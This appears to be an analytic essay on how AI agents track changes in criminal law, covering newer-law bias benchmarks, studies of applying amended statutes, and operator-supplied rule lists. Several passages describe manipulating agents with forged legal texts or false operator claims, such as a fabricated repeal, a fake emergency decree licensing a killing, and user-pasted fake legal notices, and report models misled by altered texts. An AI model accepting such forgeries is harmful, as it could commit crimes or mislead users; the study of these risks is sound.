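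One question concerns a doctor convicted of performing an abortion in Korea, where the Constitutional Court first upheld the abortion ban and later ruled against it. *Playing with Temporality* (Ng, 2024) explains that a criminal provision the Court finds unconstitutional normally loses its effect retroactively, but if the Court had previously upheld the provision, it loses its effect only from the day after that earlier ruling. The doctor's conviction is therefore secure only if both the abortion and the trial came before the earlier ruling.

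This rule makes it harder to treat the date of a court ruling as a repeal date in a legal database. If a developer recorded the Korean offence as ending on the day of the second ruling, the software would wrongly treat abortions performed between the two rulings as crimes. Ng criticises the rule, partly because it fits poorly with South Korea's international obligations on lex mitior.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, split by whether the rule before or after the change governed the case.

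| Model and setting | Earlier rule governs | Later rule governs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 5 | 60 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 43 | 75 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 49 | 77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal effort | 20 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 72 | 82 |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary | 6 | 56 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 48 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 62 |

The gap in the Korean results runs in the same direction as in the Chinese ones, so newer-law bias is less likely to be a quirk of the Civil Code. But reasoning helped much more clearly on the Korean questions. It raised Qwen3-30B's score on the earlier rules from 6 to 48 percent, whereas it made the model worse on the Chinese cases. The Korean questions included a statement that the law had changed and an instruction to compare dates, so they worked much like a reminder. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B also did well on the Chinese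 cases when given a reminder.

For the same reason, the Korean test does not measure whether a model would notice on its own that an offence had lapsed. An agent reviewing old conduct would normally get the facts without a description of the later change in the law.

In another 100 questions, models had to identify why the outcome of similar cases changed. In one, Korean courts came to treat forced sex between spouses as rape even while the marriage continued. The best model recognised 90 percent of the changes that came from new or invalidated legal text, but no model recognised more than 54 percent of those that came from an explicit change of precedent. This weakness matters for old offences whose wording has stayed the same, because comparing dated versions of the statute would not reveal a change of precedent.

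### Milder and harsher criminal laws

In criminal law, the effect of newer-law bias depends on whether the new law is harsher or more lenient. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国刑法修正案（十一）* (2020), the eleventh amendment to the Criminal Law, both shortened the possible sentence for one kind of conduct and exposed some children to prosecution for the first time. It passed on 26 December 2020 and took effect on 1 March 2021.

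The shorter sentence is for throwing objects from buildings. Cai and Li (2023), in *Judicial determination of high-altitude object throwing crime*, analysed 69 judgments from before the amendment and found that courts had used the offence of endangering public safety by dangerous methods in 44 of them. That offence carries three to ten years in prison. The amendment created a separate offence of throwing objects from a height, with a maximum of one year.

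Suppose a man threw a bottle from a tower block in November 2020 and was tried in April 2021. Article 12 of China's Criminal Law applies the law in force at the time of the act unless the new law is milder. A model that always preferred the newest law would give a maximum sentence of one year, and it could well be right even though it ignored the dates. It would be wrong if the act also constituted a more serious offence, because the more serious offence would then apply. This seems to be rare in practice. Cai and Li found 20 judgments after the amendment that mentioned the older, more serious offence, but the court convicted the defendant of it in only one.

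The same amendment lowered the minimum age of criminal responsibility from 14 to 12 for some killings and very serious injuries, if China's highest prosecution office approves the prosecution. A 13-year-old who killed someone in January 2021 could not be guilty of a crime, because the amendment had passed but not yet taken effect. A model that applied the newest law would wrongly conclude that the child could be prosecuted, even though the change is not retroactive.

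A general reminder to apply the law in force at the time of the events would correct the answer about the child but could lead to a wrong answer about the bottle. A reminder for criminal cases would need to state the country's rule on milder laws. In India or the United States, for example, a savings clause usually preserves the old penalty, so preferring the newer law would often be wrong even when it is milder.

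Anyone the bottle injured could also bring a civil claim. The Supreme People's Court's rules apply the Civil Code to objects thrown before 2021, even if that is worse for the person who threw them. A model could therefore be right to use the newer law in the civil case for a reason that doesn't apply in the criminal one. A test for newer-law bias in criminal law would need to include both milder and harsher changes. If it included only milder ones from countries that follow lex mitior, a model that ignored dates could get nearly every answer right.

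A model's tendency to apply the newer law does less harm when an agent is deciding whether to act today, because the agent then needs the newest law in force. But its answer can still be outdated, because the newest law in the model's training data may since have been replaced.

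## Rules and amended texts supplied by the operator

An operator that hears of a change in the law can tell its agent directly instead of waiting for a new model or relying on a search to find it. The quickest way is a standing instruction that the model receives before every task, such as "Since 1 July 2026 it has been a crime to use software to buy concert tickets in bulk for resale." But whoever writes it will probably leave out what counts as "bulk" and who is exempt.

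The operator can also paste in the amended provision. This gives the model the exact wording, but the model must work out how the new text differs from the version it learned. The text may also lack a start date, as Britain's offence of making fake intimate images did.

A maintained list of rules takes the most work. Each rule is a separate record with its own dates and source, so ordinary software can filter out the records for other places and periods before the model reads the list.

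### One rule and one decision

The invented ticket agency's agent again has a January training cutoff and does not know about the ban on bulk buying that starts in July, but this time the agency's lawyer adds a record to a list.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The whole country |
| Conduct | Using software to buy more than ten tickets to one event for resale |
| Start date | 1 July 2026 |
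| End date | None |
| Source | Ticket Sales Act 2026, section 4, and the order that brought it into force |
| Earlier acts | Purchases before 1 July are not an offence, and the agency may still resell those tickets |
| Review date | 1 October 2026 |

On 14 August the owner asks the agent to buy 400 tickets for a December concert. The owner also wants it to put them on a resale site, along with 150 tickets for the same concert that the agency bought in June. With the record, the agent can check each point in turn:

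1. **Place:** The agency and the ticket seller are both in the country, so the rule applies.
2. **Date:** The purchase would happen on 14 August, after the start date, and the rule has no end date.
3. **Conduct:** The agent is software, 400 is more than ten, and the tickets are for resale.
4. **Earlier acts:** The agency bought the 150 tickets before 1 July, so it may resell them.
5. **Review date:** The record is not yet due for review.

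The agent therefore refuses to buy the 400 tickets, cites section 4, and lists the 150 for sale. With only the one-sentence instruction, it might have refused to sell the June tickets too.

If the owner asks again in November and nobody has reviewed the record, the agent should keep refusing and ask for a review, because most offences will still be in force after the review date. If the overdue record is of a repeal, the agent should stop permitting the conduct until someone confirms that the repeal still stands, because legislatures sometimes bring an offence back, as Oregon did with drug possession.

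### Applying a revised offence

Such a list is useful only if the model applies the rules it receives, even when its training suggests a different answer. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this with revised provisions of Chinese criminal law. It covered five models that predict the outcome of a case from its facts, ranging from older neural networks to large language models.

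The researchers divide an offence into six components. In an invented example, a public official (subject) who sells (action) medical records (object), more than 500 of them (objective condition), knowing that the buyer will misuse them (subjective condition), faces up to three years in prison (sentence). A revision can widen or narrow the scope of the offence, add or remove a condition, or change the sentence. Applying these changes to the different components gives 31 types of revision.

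Courts have not yet decided cases under a newly revised law, so there are no judgments to use as an answer key. Han and colleagues instead used metamorphic testing, which checks whether an output changes in the expected way when the input changes. Suppose legislators extend the invented offence from public officials to everyone. An official who sold 600 records is guilty under both versions, but a nurse at a private clinic is guilty only under the new one. If M(F, L) is the model's verdict on facts F under law L, the tester expects

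M(official, new) = M(official, old)

M(nurse, new) ≠ M(nurse, old)

Han and colleagues report that the models were reliable when the verdict should stay the same but struggled when it should change. A model that ignored the revised text would still pass the first kind of test, so only cases where the verdict should change, like the nurse's, can show that a model used the new law.

Large language models adapted better only when the revision changed the penalty. A model can copy a new number from the text, but it has to check a new condition against the facts. An operator that tests its agent by asking for the new maximum sentence could therefore overestimate how well the agent handles amendments.

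All the models also did better with explicit changes than with reworded ones. For example, legislators could extend a licensing offence for sellers of "cars and motorcycles" by adding "boats", or by replacing the list with "any motorised means of transport". Both versions cover a speedboat, but only the first contains the word "boats". Han and colleagues suspect that the models match keywords instead of understanding meaning. An operator could help by adding examples to a rule record, though the agent might then overlook conduct missing from them.

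Newer models probably do better. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, usually applied the correct older text in the German test, but that test covered no criminal offences. Nobody appears to have repeated LawShift's criminal law tests with the models operators now use.

### Changing the model instead of its instructions

An operator could also try to put the new law into the model itself. *LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of doing this against simply supplying the text. Annotators from law schools invented 180 amendments to China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, so no model could have learned them in training. For each amendment, they wrote a multiple-choice question about a case, with a correct answer that the amendment changed.

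The researchers tested four small models. Their methods included:

- **Text in the prompt:** The model received the correct amended article with the question.
- **Keyword search:** Software searched 110,750 documents, which included old and new versions of the law, and gave the model the three best matches.
- **Full retraining:** The researchers adjusted all the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, until it reproduced the new articles.
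- **Self-Edit:** The model wrote questions and answers about each new article, and the researchers then trained it on them.
- **ROME:** Software wrote the new content directly into one layer of the model.

The table gives the results for Baichuan2-13B as percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Reciting the new article exactly | Deciding cases under it |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.1 | 42.2 |
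| Text in the prompt | 32.2 | 64.4 |
| Keyword search | 7.2 | 45.0 |
| Full retraining | 76.7 | 44.4 |
| Self-Edit | 100.0 | 46.7 |
| ROME | 2.8 | 0.0 |

Self-Edit taught the model to recite every amended article but barely improved its decisions. Similarly, after full retraining, LegalAID-7B, a model specialised in Chinese law, recited 94 percent of the articles exactly but decided only 40 percent of the cases correctly, up from 37 percent with no update. An operator that checked a retrained model by asking it to quote the new offence could wrongly conclude that the update had worked.

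Putting the legal text in the prompt gave the best results on cases for all four models, with gains of 7 to 22 percentage points. Search did much worse, partly because it often missed the right article. When the task was to recite an amended article, keyword search found the article only about half the time, and semantic search never did. An operator that knows which provision changed can avoid this problem by supplying its text.

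Self-Edit and ROME, which change the model itself, also badly damaged what the models knew about laws that had not changed. ROME left three of the four models unable to decide any case correctly. When a legislature repeals an offence, an operator can delete its text from a prompt in seconds but would have to retrain a model that had learned it.

Baichuan2-13B got more than a third of its decisions wrong even when given the correct text, so supplying an amendment did not guarantee that the model would apply it. The models tested are now very old, and current ones would score higher.

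### When the supplied text is false

The more closely a model follows the text it receives, the more damage a false text can do. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions on how European Union laws affect one another, for example when one repeals another or extends its validity. The questions do not focus on criminal law.

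Each model answered from memory, then with the genuine legal texts, then with altered versions. The alterations changed dates, exceptions or the relationship between two laws, or added distracting information, and they suggested a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed the models to disregard anything that seemed misleading. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models.

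| Model | Memory | Genuine texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

Each question had four options, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Three of these models did worse than that with altered texts, which means the alterations led them to wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on questions about explicit repeals fell from 98.8 percent to 7.1 percent. Altering only a fifth of the material reduced GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy to about 36 percent, from 88 percent when all of it was genuine.

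Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to mislead, but their figures support this only weakly. GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B scored almost the same with altered texts (13.7 and 13.4 percent), although one is six times the size of the other. On medical questions, both GPT-OSS models resisted false information far better than the smaller models. The differences may come from how developers trained each model family.

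The researchers altered reference documents rather than an operator's instructions, so the study does not settle how a model would treat a false rule record supplied by an operator. The model might rely on an operator more than on a document, which would make the false record even more effective, or it might check a suspicious instruction more closely.

The result is also hard to apply to new laws. In this experiment, resisting the altered text was good because the model often remembered the correct version. But when a legislature changes an offence after the training cutoff, the model should follow the new text because its memory is out of date. It cannot tell a genuine amendment from a forged one by comparing them with its memory, since both contradict what it learned.

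A useful test would therefore include both. The tester would give an agent some genuine amendments from after its cutoff and some forged ones, and calculate

score = share of genuine changes applied − share of forged changes applied

An agent scores 0 if it believes every text it receives or none of them. LawShift rewards models for applying the text they receive, while the study of altered texts rewards them for resisting it, so an agent could do well on either one by always doing the same thing.

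### Operators who are late, mistaken or dishonest

An operator's rules can be out of date too. If the ticket agency's lawyer did not notice the July ban until September, the agent would spend two months buying tickets illegally. An outdated list could be worse than none, because the agent might assume it is complete and not search for newer laws. The list should state which laws it covers and when someone last checked it.

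Honest operators also make mistakes. Many rely on news reports and law firm briefings, which can be wrong about when a law takes effect, as some were about Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026. An operator with offices in London and Belfast could easily apply an English offence in Northern Ireland, where it is not yet law.

The operator may also profit from the conduct in question. The ticket agency's owner could delete the lawyer's record or add a false one stating that a court had suspended the ban. If the Act exempted "authorised partners" without defining them, the owner could write a record that classed the agency as one, perhaps without lying.

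This is especially serious when the operator is a government. In O'Keefe and colleagues' scenario, a president orders military AI agents to kill a senator. The president could add that an emergency decree had made the killing lawful. If the agents took their principal's word for what the law was, their duty to obey the law would not stop a principal who was willing to lie.

An operator can also benefit from falsely claiming that something is illegal. An employer might tell its staff's AI assistant that comparing salaries is a crime, or a landlord might have a tenants' chatbot call a lawful rent strike illegal. An agent that believed such a claim would mislead the people it talks to, though it would commit no offence by believing it.

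### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, compares an operator to a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer". Claude should generally follow an operator's instructions without needing a reason, but not instructions to behave illegally or cause serious harm. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give the operator.

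The exception for illegal instructions works well when the model already knows that the act is a crime. It helps less when the model relies on the operator to learn what the law is. An operator who writes "buy 400 tickets, even though that is now a crime" triggers the exception, but one who writes "the ban has been lifted, so buy 400 tickets" may not.

Anthropic partly addresses this by asking for more caution with instructions that unlock behaviour than with those that restrict it, so Claude should accept a claimed new offence more readily than a claimed repeal. This suits an agent deciding whether to act, because refusing lawful work usually does less harm than committing a crime. But Anthropic also writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe, so an agent that rejected every claimed repeal would not meet its standard either.

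How Claude should treat an update also depends on where it appears. A rule in the operator's standing instructions carries the operator's authority, but Anthropic wants Claude to treat documents and search results as information to evaluate, and not to obey any instructions in them. If a user pastes in an unverified message supposedly from the operator, Claude should trust it only as much as it would trust a user, though it can be less wary if following the message would make it more cautious. This helps protect against a user who invents a legal department notice about a repeal.

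When one Claude model directs others, it acts as their operator or user. If it accepts a false claim that a law was repealed and passes the claim on, the others receive it from a source they have reason to trust. A safer design would pass on the original record and its source rather than only the conclusion.

Anthropic says that, whatever an operator instructs, Claude should by default not deceive users in ways that could cause real harm or help with clearly illegal actions against them. The employer's false claim about salaries would seem to fall under the rule on deception, but only if Claude recognised the claim as false.

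Anthropic could also distribute legal updates itself. It explains in its summary of the constitution that it issues more specific guidelines, which often contain knowledge or context "that Claude doesn't have by default". A guideline listing major new offences would fit that description and not depend on each operator's honesty, although one company could hardly track every country's criminal law.

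OpenAI's rules have changed more often. In the first version of its Model Spec, presented in *Introducing the Model Spec*, the company told models not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". In a note, it acknowledged that legality can depend on where the operator and the user are. The example was a request for shoplifting tips, a case that recent amendments are unlikely to affect.

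In early 2025 OpenAI ranked the rule on complying with the law above operators' instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarised the order of authority as platform, developer, user, guideline and finally untrusted text, with later instructions taking priority over earlier ones at the same level. Giving priority to later instructions could cause trouble in a list of legal rules. If an operator pasted in the new version of an offence but forgot to delete an old version further down, the agent might follow the old one because it came later. Dates in each record would let the agent choose according to when each version was in force.

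The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included an exception for local law. OpenAI promised that customising or localising its products would not override the Spec's more important principles, "except as it relates to legal compliance". It encouraged operators to make the same promise but did not require them to. The exception allows national law to change a model's behaviour, but an operator could also present a business preference as a legal requirement.

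OpenAI revised the Spec twice in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) states that the August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A claim that Parliament repealed a law last spring can be such a premise. The 29 October revision reorganised the guidance around five values, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Obeying the law is not one of the five, and the announcement does not mention how a model should treat an operator's claim that the law has changed.

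### The case for operator rules

Operators often have relevant information that a general legal database lacks. A ticket agency is likely to follow ticketing law closely, and it knows where its customers are and which licences it holds. Its lawyer can also record changes in the law that don't alter the statute's text, such as the Indian ruling on adultery.

A single edit can also reach all of an operator's agents the same day, whereas a developer may not release a model with a later cutoff for months. The operator can write the record in advance and give it a start date, so that the agents change their behaviour when the law takes effect.

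A list also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. If each record names its author and source, an investigator can find out who told the agent that something was no longer an offence. If the agent instead relies on outdated information from its training, it may be impossible to trace the error to any person's decision. Under Anthropic's terms, operators already accept responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms.

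Separate lists also limit the spread of mistakes, because a wrong entry in one company's list affects only that company's agents.

### The case against

The main objection is that a law-following agent is supposed to restrain the person or body it serves, whether or not they act in good faith. If the operator also writes the law that the agent follows, the restraint depends on the operator's good faith. This is a serious problem when a company or official wants to break the law, but a minor one when a company wants to obey it and only needs its agent to know about a new offence.

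Operators mostly want to avoid prosecution, so they have good reason to keep accurate lists of the offences that the authorities enforce. This incentive gives much less protection when detection is unlikely or when the operator controls the police, which are the cases where a law-following agent would be most valuable.

Cost is also a problem. A bank can pay lawyers to maintain a list of hundreds of records, but a small shop that rents an agent cannot. Thousands of operators would also have to repeat the same research, and their lists would differ, so one agent could treat an act as lawful while another in the same street treated it as criminal. A shared public list would reduce the duplication, but a mistake in it would affect many more agents.

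If the list is long, the agent or the software around it also has to search for the relevant record, and that search can fail for the same reasons as a search of a legal database. A model may also have every relevant rule and still fail to apply it. In the Chinese civil cases, for example, some models improved little after a reminder to check dates.

These objections are much stronger against letting operators remove prohibitions than against letting them add new ones. A reasonable compromise is for an agent to accept an operator's claim that something has become an offence, at least until it can check, but to require independent evidence of a repeal.

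### Checking a claimed change

The most useful check is for the agent to open an official citation itself. A copy of the text in the operator's instructions is not enough, because models readily followed altered legal texts. To check the ticket agency's claim that the ban had ended, the agent would look for the repealing Act or court order on the government's or court's own website, then confirm that it covers the right offence and place and has taken effect.

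Requiring a published source would also make secret changes harder to use. A president who claimed that a decree had legalised a killing would have to publish the decree before the agents accepted it, and lawyers and journalists could then challenge it. The requirement would not protect anyone if the government published an unlawful decree, so the agents would also need to consider whether the decree was valid.

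An official website can lag behind the law, so finding no repeal there does not prove that the operator is wrong. If the agent also searches newer Acts and orders and still finds no support for a repeal, it should not carry out the disputed step, but it can continue with the rest of the job, as the ticket agent does when it sells the June tickets.

When the operator's record contradicts an official source, the decision should go to a person who has legal knowledge and is not the one who wants the task done. At the ticket agency, that would be the lawyer, not the owner. In a very small business, the owner may be the only person available, so the agent would need to consult an outside adviser or keep refusing.

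Such reviews take time, and users would soon get annoyed and ignore an agent that requested one for every minor discrepancy. The operator could reserve them for conflicts that must be resolved to tell whether an act is a crime. A disagreement between two sources about the maximum sentence, for instance, does not affect whether the agent should buy the tickets.

When the agent judges a past act, a mistake in either direction can harm someone, so refusing is not a safe default. If it cannot confirm the operator's claim, it should give the reviewer both versions of the law, their dates and the conflicting sources, and leave the conclusion open.
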